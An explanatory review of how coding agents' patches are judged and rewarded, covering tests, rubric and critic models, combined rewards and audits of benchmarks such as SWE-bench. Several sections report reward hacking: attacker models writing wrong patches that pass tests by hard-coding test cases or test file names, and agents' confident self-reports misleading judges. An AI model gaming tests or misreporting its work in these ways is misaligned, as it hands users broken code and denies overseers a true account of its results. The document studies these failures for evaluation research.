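Patches that pass every test sometimes fail a rubric. In one case, users of the plotting library Matplotlib reported a crash when saving a figure that contained a small inset plot. The patch avoided the crash by returning a box of zero size, and it passed the hidden tests. But the library ignored the inset when laying out the saved figure, so the inset could end up in the wrong place. The rubric required the inset to keep its position and size.

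GPT-5 classed 54% of such rejections as useful and 46% as redundant, too prescriptive or otherwise mistaken. Since GPT-5 had also graded the rubrics, human experts need to confirm the 54% figure. Even the patches that human developers originally merged scored only 0.82 on average under Sonnet's rubrics, partly because the rubrics could be too specific about where an edit should go. Raghavendra and colleagues have not yet used rubrics as a training reward, and they list reward hacking among the problems they expect.

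### Critics

A critic is a model that writes comments on code, much as a human reviewer does. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a critic called CriticGPT from a GPT-4 model. They wanted to help the people who rate ChatGPT's answers, because training rewards faults that the raters miss.

McAleese and colleagues had contractors insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. For each bug, the contractors wrote the comment that a good reviewer would have made and checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three tries. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and these rankings were used to train a reward model, which was used to train the critic. Because the raters knew what a critique should find, they could tell a useful one from one that only sounded expert. When the researchers left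 out the inserted bugs, raters agreed with each other less and the resulting critics were much worse.

Raters preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases for naturally occurring errors and more than 80% for inserted bugs. The human reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python, typically spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code, and could run it. McAleese and colleagues think the reviewers did worse mainly because they made fewer comments, and to a lesser extent because they didn't know the libraries involved.

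Critiques with more claims identified more real bugs but also contained more imaginary ones. CriticGPT therefore generates 28 candidate critiques and picks the one with the highest total of the reward model's score and a bonus for each passage criticised. Raising the bonus catches more real bugs but also produces more imaginary ones. People who edited the model's critiques caught about as many real bugs as the model alone and kept fewer of the imaginary ones.

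McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would produce the best training data. They also assumed, without testing, that better reviews would lead to a better code model. Most of their examples were short pieces of code in a single file.

Changes to whole repositories have proved harder to judge. Zeng and colleagues compared several newer models that score patches without writing comments. They measured AUC, the probability that a judge scores a random correct patch above a random wrong one. Guessing gives 50%. On patches from SWE-bench Verified, four verifiers trained for the task had AUCs between 48.6% and 66.7%, while four general-purpose models without that training had AUCs between 69.4% and 75.9%. None of the trained verifiers looked at the repository while scoring.

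### Following the code without running it

Some 2026 papers propose ways to make a judge's reading more rigorous. Ugare and Chandra at Meta give the judge a template to fill in. The judge must state what each patch changes, trace what would happen in each test, and cite the code that supports each step before drawing a conclusion.

One of their examples comes from Django, a Python web framework. Two patches try to print the last two digits of years before 1000. One uses `format(self.data.year, "04d")[-2:]` and the other `'%02d' % (self.data.year % 100)`. For the year 476, both appear to give 76, and a judge without the template called them equivalent. With the template, the judge looked up `format` and found that this file defines its own function with that name, which expects a date instead of a number, so the first patch would crash.

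On 170 deliberately difficult pairs of patches, the template raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 78.2% to 88.8%, though the judge took 2.8 times as many steps. On 200 patches from a coding agent, half of them correct, accuracy was 93.0% with the template, 87.5% with a single reading of the patch and the files it changed, and 87.0% with free exploration of the repository but no template. For this model, the gain came from having to show evidence rather than from seeing more code. In the remaining errors, the judge left a trace unfinished, inferred what a library function did from its name, or identified a real difference but dismissed it.

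*Agentic Interpretation* (2026) restricts the judge further. Fixed rules, and not the model, decide whether the evidence collected so far justifies a verdict.

Zeng and colleagues went on to use their judge, Dockerless, as a reward. The judge reads the issue, the patch that the project actually merged and the new attempt. It writes two to four questions, such as whether other parts of the repository could break, and sends out sub-agents that can search files but not run the project. It then decides whether the patch is correct, and the probability it assigns to "correct" becomes the reward. This method trained a model with 9 billion parameters almost as well as test results did:

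| Benchmark | Before reinforcement learning | Rewarded by Dockerless | Rewarded by tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 60.6% | 62.0% | 62.4% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 47.7% | 50.0% | 51.3% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 35.3% | 35.2% | 35.7% |

This is the most direct evidence that a judge that only reads code can replace tests in training. But reinforcement learning changed the scores little with either reward, so the experiment could not have revealed much difference between them. On SWE-bench Pro, the model trained with Dockerless did not improve.

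### Similarity to the merged patch

Wei and colleagues used a much simpler reward, without tests or a judge. They gave Llama 3.3 70B an issue and the relevant files, then compared its patch with the one developers had merged. A badly formatted answer earned −1. `difflib`, a standard Python tool that measures how much of two texts matches, scored any other answer from 0 to 1. For two patches of 400 characters each, with 300 characters in matching runs, the score is 2 × 300 / 800 = 0.75.

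Given the right files and one try, the trained model fixed 34.8% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 29.6% for a version trained on worked examples and 5.4% for the original model. Much of the improvement over the original came from formatting, since only 12.2% of the original model's answers had the right format. The better-known result of 41.0% also relied on execution, because the system generated 500 patches per issue and chose one by running tests it had written.

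Rewarding partial similarity was essential, because when Wei and colleagues rewarded only exact matches, the average reward stayed near zero. Developers can fix the same bug in many ways. That variety also creates the method's main weakness, and Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the reward may discourage the model from finding different solutions that work equally well. If the merged invoice cache used both the customer's ID and the search text as its key, the faulty cache would differ from it by only a few characters and score highly, while a correct solution built on a standard caching library would score poorly. Ugare and Chandra found that similarity to the merged patch could separate right from wrong patches with at most 73% accuracy, even with the cut-off chosen to suit the test data.

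This reward is neither execution feedback nor a plausibility judgement, because nobody runs the new patch or assesses it. The reward relies instead on an earlier judgement about different code, the merged patch, which a maintainer approved, often after tests had run. It trains the model to imitate work that reviewers accepted, and it can be no better than that work.

### What a maintainer would merge

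Maintainer approval has also become a standard for evaluating models. FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, assesses whether a project's maintainers would merge a change. Cognition chose this standard partly because the evaluation group METR found that maintainers would reject many patches that score well on test-based benchmarks. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Introducing FrontierCode* that more than 20 open-source maintainers wrote the tasks and marking criteria for their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. Some criteria are blockers, and a patch that fails any of them scores zero. The others, such as readability, add to the score of a patch that passes.

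One task was to add a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, and use it to print every warning in a program. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and printed the rest directly to the error stream. The output is identical, so a test of behaviour would pass. But if someone later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, only the first line of each warning will go there. A reader can see this fault before any execution could reveal it, and the maintainer made it a blocker.

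Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and 43% more blocking criteria than the previous version. It adds criteria for thoroughness, such as fixing a bug everywhere it occurs when the request mentions only one place. At its release, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%, while Kimi K3 scored 17.7%. Kimi K3 had been closer to Opus 5.5 on the previous version, where they scored 44.2% and 54.6% respectively.

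FrontierCode supports the claim that tests alone are not enough. Its design favours tests for anything a machine can check, including correctness, and uses a model to read the diff for qualities such as style. It also doesn't assume that a merged change is right. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the project's own pull request, and reviewers often found overlooked edge cases in the originals. An automated audit also found a security vulnerability in one merged change. These findings are a problem for any method that treats the merged patch as the correct answer.

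### Judges that depend on tests

One objection is that many of these judges depend on the tests they are supposed to replace. Zeng and colleagues trained Dockerless on 3,700 issues for which they had test results, and kept only the examples in which the judge's verdict agreed with the tests. SWE-RM, another reward model that doesn't run code, also learned to predict test results. When an incorrect patch passes the tests, a judge trained this way learns to accept it too.

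The methods depend on tests to different degrees:

| Method | What it needs to score a patch | How its developers used test results |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic Rubrics | Issue and repository | To measure accuracy |
| Ugare and Chandra's template | Repository, merged patch and test code | To measure accuracy |
| Dockerless | Issue, repository and merged patch | To train the judge and measure accuracy |
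| CriticGPT | Request and code | Not used; people inserted the bugs and ranked the critiques |

Ugare and Chandra's 93% comes from a judge that could read the tests. With such a judge, a trainer may be able to skip building an environment, but only for a project that has tests. Dockerless can score patches in a project without tests, but only for past issues that already have a merged solution. Agentic Rubrics and CriticGPT can score new work. User responses can too, and Cursor, which makes a code editor, has trained its models on them.

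Defenders of these judges can reply that training a judge on test results is a sensible use of tests, because a trainer can build a few thousand runnable tasks once, train the judge on them, and then apply it to millions of changes that nobody can easily run. They are assuming that the judge works as well on those changes as on the ones used to check it. The benchmarks cannot show this, because they consist of public projects with working tests, and Ugare and Chandra warn that models may already have seen these tasks in training.

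Scoring the judge against tests also hides any advantage it may have over them. The rubric rejected the Matplotlib patch that misplaced the inset, but the patch passed the hidden tests, so the comparison counted the rejection as a mistake. A fairer check for both problems could use inserted bugs, as CriticGPT's evaluation did. Programmers could add known faults to a project that has no tests, mix in changes they know to be sound, and count how many of each the judge gets right.

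## The case for combining the two signals

The third position is that a patch that passes the tests should always rank above one that fails, and a judge should rank patches with the same test result. This keeps what each camp values most about its signal, since reassuring comments don't affect test results and a judge can grade more finely than tests can.

The case for combining the two signals depends on them making different mistakes. If the judge were wrong about the same patches as the tests, adding it would help little.

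### Choosing among finished attempts

Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *R2E-Gym*, studied this for choosing among finished patches, the task on which Raghavendra and colleagues tested their rubrics. The R2E-Gym agent, a 32-billion-parameter model, made 26 attempts at each issue in SWE-bench Verified. A single attempt solved 34.4% of the issues. At least one of the 26 attempts was correct for 64.4% of them, which is the highest score any verifier could reach by choosing among the attempts.

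Their execution-based verifier is a second agent that explores the repository and writes new tests. It also runs the project's existing tests and rules out any patch that passes fewer of them than the best patch. Their judge is a smaller model that reads the patch and the record of the agent's work, then answers YES or NO. As the number of attempts grew, selection levelled off at 43.7% with the tests alone and 42.8% with the judge alone. Selection with both reached 51.0%.

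The tests alone recovered 31% of the 30-point gap between a single attempt and perfect selection, the judge alone recovered 28%, and the two together recovered 55%. The combined gain is close to the 59% sum of the separate gains, which suggests that the tests and the judge mostly fail on different issues.

The tests' main weakness was that they produced ties. For most issues, fewer than a fifth of the generated tests separated the top-ranked correct patches from the top-ranked wrong ones. Many passed on the original buggy code, so they did not reproduce the bug, and many others failed even on the correct solution. For a few issues, up to a tenth of the tests were "toxic", meaning they passed a wrong patch and failed a correct one.

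The judge rarely produces ties, because its score can take any value between 0 and 1, but the agent's own account of its work could mislead it. In one failed attempt to fix a bug in SymPy, a mathematics library, the judge accepted the patch after giving most attention to passages where the agent said its fix worked and handled edge cases.

The agent's record still helped the judge. Selection performance fell from 42.8% to 37.6% when the judge saw only the patch, but only to 41.4% when Jain and colleagues removed the agent's written thoughts. The rest of the record consists of commands and their output, including the results of any tests the agent ran, so a judge that reads it also sees some execution feedback.

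Jain and colleagues combine the verifiers by first using the judge to shortlist patches. They then score each shortlisted patch by adding the judge's score to the number of generated tests the patch passes. A patch that passes eight tests and gets 0.4 from the judge scores 8.4, ahead of one that passes seven and gets 0.9. The judge's score therefore affects the order only of shortlisted patches that pass the same number of tests. Shortlisting raised the result from 49.8% to 51.0%, probably because it left fewer bad patches that toxic tests could move up the ranking.

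### A judge trained on test results

Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, used a similar combination as a training reward. They first trained a judge, also called SWE-RM, with 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active at a time. For the training data, three models made more than 400,000 attempts at tasks with tests. Shum and colleagues labelled an attempt YES if it passed the fail-to-pass tests and NO otherwise. They dropped tasks that no attempt had solved, because many of these had unfair tests or vague descriptions, and about 100,000 usable attempts remained.

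The judge reads the whole trajectory, meaning every message, command and output, followed by the patch. It answers with a single word, and its score is the normalised probability of YES:

score = P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO))

If the model gives YES a probability of 0.6 and NO a probability of 0.2, the score is 0.75.

Reading whole trajectories requires a large context window, which is the amount of text a model can take in at once. Only 12.5% of the trajectories fit in a window of 32,000 tokens, or word fragments, while 99.5% fit in one of 128,000. The final judge has a window of 256,000. Using it to choose among 32 attempts on SWE-bench Verified raised the score of Qwen3-Coder-Flash from 51.6% to 62.0% and that of the larger Qwen3-Coder-Max from 67.0% to 74.6%.

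An outside test on newer models found smaller gains. In *Before the Rollout Ends*, Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used SWE-RM to choose among eight attempts. It reached 61.6% on Nemotron 3 Ultra and 67.6% on Qwen 3.6 27B, each about three points better than random choice. The gains were smaller partly because there were fewer attempts to choose from. Yao and colleagues also suspect that SWE-RM transfers poorly because it was trained mainly on Qwen3-Coder's attempts. This matters for training because the behaviour of the model being trained also moves away from what SWE-RM was trained on.

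### Equal at selection, unequal as rewards

Shum and colleagues' most useful finding is that two early versions of their judge were almost equally good at selection but not as training rewards. Verifier A improved selection by 4.7 points and verifier B by 4.5. Learning was steady with A as the reward, but with B training became unstable and eventually collapsed.

Selection depends only on which attempt gets the highest score, while training uses every score. Suppose a judge gives two correct attempts 0.9 and 0.2, and two wrong ones 0.6 and 0.5. The highest score belongs to a correct attempt, so selection succeeds. But the average is 0.55, so in training the second correct attempt has an advantage of −0.35, the lowest in the group, and the wrong attempt that scored 0.6 has an advantage of +0.05.

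Zeng and colleagues compared judges by AUC, which measures this ability to discriminate across all attempts. A's AUC was 0.095 higher than B's, so B put nearly one more pair in every ten in the wrong order than A did.

The verifiers also differed in calibration, which is how closely a verifier's confidence matches how often it is right. If only 60% of the attempts it scores around 0.9 are correct, it is overconfident by 0.3. Shum and colleagues sorted the scores into ten bands, measured the gap between confidence and accuracy in each, and averaged the gaps, weighting each band by its number of attempts. A was better calibrated, with an average gap a third the size of B's.

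They argue mathematically that discrimination and calibration both matter, because wrongly ordered pairs push the model in the wrong direction and miscalibrated scores distort the size of each push. But their analysis treats the raw score as the reward, whereas their training compares each attempt with its group, so a judge that scores every attempt 0.2 too high produces the same advantages as one without that error. Yao and colleagues make the same point about their own judge, which only needs to get the differences within a group right. Discrimination within a task may therefore matter more than calibration across tasks.

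The experiment cannot separate the two because A was better on both. The judges' training data also differed. Each judge had 20,000 examples, but A's came from several models and collections, with two successes for every failure, while B's came from one collection, with four failures for every success.

### The combined reward

Shum and colleagues add the judge's score to a fixed amount that depends on the outcome:

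| Outcome | Reward | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Patch passes the tests | 1 + score | 1 to 2 |
| Patch fails the tests | score | 0 to 1 |
| Agent doesn't finish | score − 0.5 | −0.5 to 0.5 |

A failing patch cannot outrank a passing one. Even if the judge gives the failing patch 0.99 and the passing one 0.01, their rewards are 0.99 and 1.01.

In the example, the judge's confident mistake also shrinks the reward gap between passing and failing from 1 to 0.02. A failing patch can even have a positive advantage. Suppose one attempt passes with a judge's score of 0.1, and three fail with scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. The rewards are 1.1, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, with an average of 0.55. The passing patch has an advantage of +0.55 and the failing patch that the judge scored 0.9 has +0.35, so training makes both more likely. With tests alone, that failing patch would have had an advantage of −0.25.

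When every attempt fails, the judge alone decides what the model learns. Take four finished attempts that all fail the tests:

| Judge's score | Advantage, tests only | Advantage, combined | Combined, divided by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | +0.45 | +1.67 |
| 0.3 | 0 | −0.05 | −0.19 |
| 0.2 | 0 | −0.15 | −0.56 |
| 0.1 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.93 |

With tests only, the model would learn nothing from this group. The combined reward makes the first attempt more likely, even though it failed. Shum and colleagues also divide by the group's standard deviation, which is about 0.27 here. The first attempt therefore gets a push of +1.67, almost as strong as the +1.73 that the only passing attempt in a group of four would get from tests alone.

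The division also discards the overall level of the judge's scores. Scores of 0.08, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01 would rate all four attempts as almost certainly wrong, yet they give the same final column.

Suppose a two-customer test has rejected all four attempts at the invoice task. The attempt that scored 0.8 could be the original faulty cache, while the others could be programs that crash. Moving towards the cache may be progress, because the cache only needs the customer's ID in its key to pass. But if the model never makes that change, training keeps rewarding code that looks right but exposes customers' invoices.

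Shum and colleagues sample 16 attempts per task. All 16 fail in about 19% of groups if the model solves a task one time in ten, and in about 44% if it solves the task one time in twenty. They reduce this problem by leaving out tasks that are too easy or too hard.

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) also found that tasks no attempt solves are much more likely than others to have unclear instructions or tests that don't match the request. A good judge could help here by favouring a correct patch that a bad test rejected. But SWE-RM's training data contained no unsolved tasks, even though its scores have the most influence on them.

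### What the combination gained

Shum and colleagues started each training run from the same Qwen3 model, also with 30 billion parameters, and varied the reward. Given one attempt per issue, the model solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified with the combined reward and 51.8% with tests only. With the judge alone, the model improved faster at first than with tests only but finished weaker, which Shum and colleagues attribute to errors in the judge's scores that no test corrected.

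They also tried the trained models on four other benchmarks:

| Reward | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined | 22.4% | 35.7% | 20.0% | 32.5% |
| Judge only | 20.4% | 33.0% | 18.8% | 31.3% |
| Tests only | 20.0% | 33.3% | 18.5% | 30.0% |
| Badly calibrated judge only | 12.0% | 21.0% | 10.0% | 15.0% |

Combining the two signals gives the best results in every comparison, 1.5 to 2.5 points above tests alone. The good judge alone roughly matches the tests, while the badly calibrated one does much worse. The badly calibrated judge was trained on only 5,000 examples and had a lower AUC, so calibration may not be the main cause. It was also the only reward in its run, so the experiment doesn't show whether adding test results would have limited the drop in performance.

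A three-point difference on SWE-bench Verified is 15 of its 500 issues, and a score near 50% on 500 issues has a standard error of about 2.2 points. The other benchmarks make it more likely that this model is better, but they don't measure how much results would vary between training runs. Shum and colleagues show one curve per reward. They used a single base model, and the judge started from the same Qwen3 base. The training tasks also came from two of the collections used to train the judge, so it may already have learned which attempts at some of those tasks pass.

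### Giving the judge less room

Other experiments also support combining the two signals, but suggest that the judge should have less influence than in Shum and colleagues' formula. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) studied mathematical reasoning, using an automatic answer checker instead of tests. Its method, HERO, lets the judge adjust the checker's score only slightly. On problems whose answers are easy to check, answers the checker rejects score between −0.05 and 0.05, and those it accepts score between 0.95 and 1.05.

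HERO averaged 62.0% on four sets of such problems, compared with 58.3% for the checker alone and 56.4% for the judge alone. A plain weighted sum of the two signals reached at most 58.7%, hardly better than the checker. When the judge provided the only reward on problems whose answers the checker could not confirm, the judge's scores kept rising while the model's accuracy on a standard test set fell from about 75% to almost zero within 150 steps.

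For code, *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the model being trained to judge its own attempts. The model compares pairs of attempts that had the same test result, with the merged patch for reference. The judge's input leaves out the model's thinking, so it contains the agent's actions but not the confident announcements that misled Jain and colleagues' judge. In the main version, passing attempts score exactly 1 and failing ones score between −0.15 and 0.15. The adjustments within a group add up to zero, so in a group of four with one success, the average score is 0.25 and every failure has a negative advantage.

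After 400 training steps on both signals, a 14-billion-parameter model solved 34.7% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 32.1% when trained on tests alone. A 32-billion-parameter model gained 1.1 points in a shorter run. When Wu and colleagues replaced the judge's adjustments with random ones from the same range, the gain disappeared. The benefit therefore came from the judge's ranking and not just from adding different scores to groups where the tests gave no signal.

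Nearly all of the gain came from grading failed attempts. In the shorter run of the 14-billion-parameter model, tests alone gave 31.0%, grading only the passing attempts gave 32.0%, grading only the failing ones gave 33.2%, and grading both gave 33.1%. HERO's ablations also favoured grading wrong answers. These results fit the argument about wasted groups better than the argument that judges can recognise the better code among working patches. But a benchmark that counts passes misses any improvement from a working patch to a better one, so it necessarily undervalues the second benefit.

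If the gain comes from failed groups, more detailed test results might supply it without a judge. Surge AI's partial credit is a simple version of this. *Beyond Binary (2026)* illustrates a problem with partial credit using 100 easy tests, each passed by 95% of attempts, and one hard test passed by only 20%. An attempt that passes 90 easy tests and the hard one has made real progress, but it falls below the group's average on the easy tests and can have a negative advantage. The paper proposes giving the large block of easy tests less weight. Even then, partial credit can only measure progress towards what the tests check.

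*SWE-TRACE* (2026) also supports combining the signals. Training with rubric-based scoring of the agent's work beat training on test results alone by 2.7 points for a 4-billion-parameter model and 2.4 points for a 30-billion-parameter one. Different groups using different judges have now found gains of one to three points, which is more persuasive than any single result.

### Better code or a better fit to the tests

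All these coding results are limited by their reliance on tests, which supply the main reward and determine the final score. For SWE-RM, tests also supplied the judge's labels. A model could therefore gain three points either by writing better code or by learning more efficiently what this kind of test usually checks.

When the judge and the tests disagree, the disagreement alone doesn't show which is right. In Yao and colleagues' training runs, a rubric judge that read only the first 40 turns of each attempt agreed with the tests on 60.9% of pairs. They point out that the disagreements could come from mistakes by the judge, useful work that the tests don't measure, or events after turn 40.

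Researchers could run a first check without any new training. They could take patches that pass their original tests, run stricter tests on them, and see whether the judge had scored the patches that still pass higher than those that now fail. Both kinds had the label YES in SWE-RM's training data, so the data didn't directly teach the judge to separate them. The check would test Shum and colleagues' belief that a judge can learn a general sense of correctness from a large and varied enough collection of data, despite some wrong labels.

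An experiment to settle whether combining the signals helps would train copies of one model with the same amount of compute and four different rewards: tests alone, tests with partial credit, tests plus a judge, and tests plus random adjustments. Each reward would need several runs. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) uses part of this design. In a preregistered study, it compares training on a weak test suite with training on a stronger one, and scores the results using only the tests that the stronger suite adds. Its problems are small Python exercises, so the design would have to be extended to whole repositories.

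The main measurement would be how many of each model's patches pass tests that weren't used to train the model or the judge. If the model trained on both signals still beat the one trained on tests alone, the judge would have improved the code itself. If it didn't, the original gain was mostly a better fit to the benchmark. If a model trained with partial credit did as well as the combination, the benefit came from grading failures, which doesn't require a judge. Experienced maintainers would still need to examine a sample of patches and run them under load, without knowing which reward had produced each one, to catch faults like the invoice cache's growing memory use.

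## How often each signal accepts wrong code or rejects right code

Researchers estimate a signal's error rate by comparing its verdicts on finished patches with those of a stricter check. Their figures can seem contradictory because some count *tasks* on which an error is possible and others count *patches* on which an error occurred. For example, a test that requires a particular error message could reject many correct patches, but a correct patch that happens to use that wording still passes.

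### Broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro is a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, with 731 public tasks from real repositories. In eight months, the share of these tasks that the best models solved rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a 2026 audit of the tasks.

An automated filter examined each task's instructions, tests and models' past attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. Investigator agents examined each task several times, searching the repository, running tests and studying how models had failed, before a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five experienced engineers formed their own view of each task before seeing the filter's analysis. The agent review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark, and the engineers found 249, or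 34.1%.

Three of the four main faults mostly cause false negatives:

| Fault | What goes wrong | Main error |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | Tests demand details of the implementation that the task never mentions | False negative |
| Underspecified prompt | The task omits behaviour that the tests require and nobody could reasonably infer | False negative |
| Misleading prompt | The task points to the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests | False negative |
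| Low-coverage tests | Tests check only part of the requested feature | False positive |

The two reviews differed most on low-coverage tests, which the agents judged to be the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks and the engineers in 9.4%. Even the higher figure is probably too low, because the filter flagged tasks partly using records of failed attempts, and a task whose tests accept wrong patches produces fewer failures. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged.

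Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) later reviewed all 731 tasks for *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, repairing 391 and removing 89. Of these 480 tasks, 403 had a fault that makes correct patches fail, and 56 had one that gives away the solution or lets an incomplete patch pass. The most common fault, found in 247 tasks, was in the grading set-up, such as a script that ran a whole project's tests and could exhaust the memory. They made many repairs across entire repositories, so 480 is not the number of tasks that had given wrong grades.

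In one of their examples, the test rejected code that followed the instructions. The task told the model to fall back on the name of an application's folder, and two agents reported `Sample.app`. The test expected `Sample` because the reference patch (the known solution) removes the `.app` ending, which the task didn't mention. In another example, the tests would have accepted wrong code. The task asked for a cache, but the tests covered only what happens when something goes wrong, so a cache that never stored anything would have passed.

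### Correct patches that fail

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, looked for both errors in SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks. Two models read every assertion (a single check within a test) in the fail-to-pass tests and flagged any that might reject a correct patch. For each flagged assertion, coding agents wrote an alternative fix that followed the issue but differed on the detail being checked, then ran the tests on it. The task counted as faulty only if the tests rejected an alternative that the models considered a reasonable reading of the issue.

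By this rule, 55% of the 2,001 tasks had tests that could reject a correct fix. About half of these cases involved behaviour that the issue never asked for. In one task, the test relied on a private method and a private flag that the issue never named.

Two members of the team checked 45 flagged assertions without knowing the verdicts, and both agreed that 33 required something that neither the issue nor the repository specified. The true share of faulty tasks may therefore be somewhat below 55%. But repairing the tasks gave good evidence that many of the faults are real. When Zhang and colleagues added the missing requirement to the issue, a small model passed an average of 2.1 more of its eight attempts, while its results on unedited tasks did not change. In one case, adding a single sentence raised the passes from zero to seven. A stated requirement can also act as a hint, although two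 models had checked whether each repair gave away the solution.

In a sample of 512 tasks, 74% of those the small model never solved had a test that could reject a correct fix, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved.

### Wrong patches that pass

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) measured how many tasks would accept a wrong patch from a model trying to submit one. The attacker, Claude Sonnet 4, saw the issue, the fail-to-pass tests and the first 30 lines of the reference patch. It proposed up to three patches meant to pass the tests without solving the issue. Rajan ran them and compared each passing patch with the reference, first by text and then by behaviour on 6 to 12 inputs.

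The tests for 11 of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks (22.4%) accepted a patch that behaved differently from the reference, as did the tests for between two and four of 16 R2E-Gym tasks. One wrong patch to Django set the required encryption options only for the exact file names used in the test.

The first version of the audit found 28.6% of the SWE-bench tasks exploitable. Rajan lowered the figure after finding that the attacker had passed three of the 14 supposedly exploitable tasks only by submitting the real fix. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* still quotes a range of 25% to 28.5% for the two collections.

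The result depends heavily on the attacker and on what counts as wrong. Claude Sonnet 5.5 found a wrong patch that passed the tests for 57.8% of the same 49 tasks, averaged over three runs. When Rajan hid the reference patch, this fell to 32.0%. Counting only differences on inputs that the issue describes reduces the 57.8% to 21.8%. Even after the long repair of SWE-Bench Pro, Rajan's attacker found wrong patches that passed for 23 of 100 sampled V2 tasks. One was a program for rewriting queries that was just a table of the 16 queries in the tests.

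Ordinary attempts aren't designed to fool the tests, so they should produce fewer such patches. Rajan checked 873 test-passing patches from the data that trained SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding agent. Of these, 19.4% behaved differently from the reference on a case described in the issue. A model reviewed these differences and classified 6.9% of the 873 patches as wrong. It classified most of the other differences as harmless, such as returning results in a different order.

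*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher figures for attempts by recent models. An auditing agent lists the task's requirements, looks for one that the patch may violate and writes a test for it. A patch counts as wrong only if it fails the test, the reference patch passes it, and a second agent agrees that the task requires the tested behaviour. By this rule, 34.4% of 4,487 passing patches were wrong.

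The share varies widely between benchmarks, but it isn't the false positive rate. The last column estimates that rate from the counts in the audit, on the assumption that every failed attempt was wrong:

| Benchmark | Attempts | Passed | Passed but refuted | Share of passes that are wrong | Share of wrong attempts that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 1,000 | 805 | 61 | 7.6% | 24% |
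| SkillsBench | 85 | 55 | 10 | 18.2% | 25% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 1,462 | 751 | 219 | 29.2% | 24% |
| DeepSWE | 6,236 | 2,848 | 1,240 | 43.5% | 27% |
| SWE-Marathon | 79 | 28 | 15 | 53.6% | 23% |

On this estimate, the tests accepted about a quarter of the wrong patches on every benchmark. SWE-bench Verified looks much better than DeepSWE mainly because a larger share of the attempts at it were correct. If the tests rejected some correct patches, as the SWE-Bench Pro audits suggest, the actual false positive rates are higher.

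Rajan also audited DeepSWE, whose developers wrote its tests from scratch to avoid the weaknesses of inherited ones, but judged only 12 of 1,344 passing patches (0.9%) wrong. The two audits covered different models and attempts, but much of the disagreement seems to be about which differences in behaviour matter. In Rajan's sample, 542 patches (40%) behaved differently from the reference on a stated requirement, close to the 43.5% that Yao and colleagues' TestJack audit refuted. Two model reviewers agreed that 47 patches in the sample were wrong. A stricter review upheld 12 of those verdicts and classed 20 of the patches as harmless and 15 as uncertain.

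Running a patch can show how it differs from the reference, but someone still has to read the task to decide whether the difference is a fault. Estimates of how often tests are wrong therefore depend on plausibility judgement. In SWE-Gym, Zhang and colleagues counted a passing patch as wrong only if two models judged it incorrect and running it confirmed that it broke existing behaviour. By this standard, 26.1% of 1,854 passing patches were wrong, and another 37.3% were undecided.

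Adding tests catches more wrong patches but can reject more correct ones. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), SWE-ABS strengthened the tests of SWE-bench Verified and rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed, or about a fifth. Before that, its developers had to revise or remove new tests in 53 of the 500 tasks because those tests required behaviour specific to the reference patch. Rajan had a model write tests to block the wrong patches, and 65 of 105 tests failed on the reference patch. When a judge model predicted that such tests would block the wrong patches, it was right in only 31 of the 61 cases that could be checked by running the tests.

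### Tests against maintainers

In a March 2026 study, four active maintainers reviewed 296 pull requests that AI models had written for SWE-bench Verified issues. Two of the maintainers work on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest, and these three projects account for 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. The five models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Without knowing who or what had written each pull request, the maintainers accepted it or requested changes, and gave their main reason. The researchers counted any patch that failed the tests as rejected.

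The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these, so the researchers divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. For example, if 60% of a model's patches passed the tests and the maintainers accepted 24%, the adjusted rate would be 24%/0.68, or about 35%, 25 points below the test result. The actual gap averaged 24.2 points (standard error 2.7), or 34.9 points without the adjustment. Even after the adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests.

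The maintainers rejected patches for three main reasons: poor code quality, damage to other code, and failure to do what the issue asked. Only the last two show that the tests accepted wrong code, since a patch can ignore a project's conventions and still work. The mix of reasons changed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more passing patches that failed to fix the issue. With Claude Opus 4, many of the remaining problems concerned only code quality.

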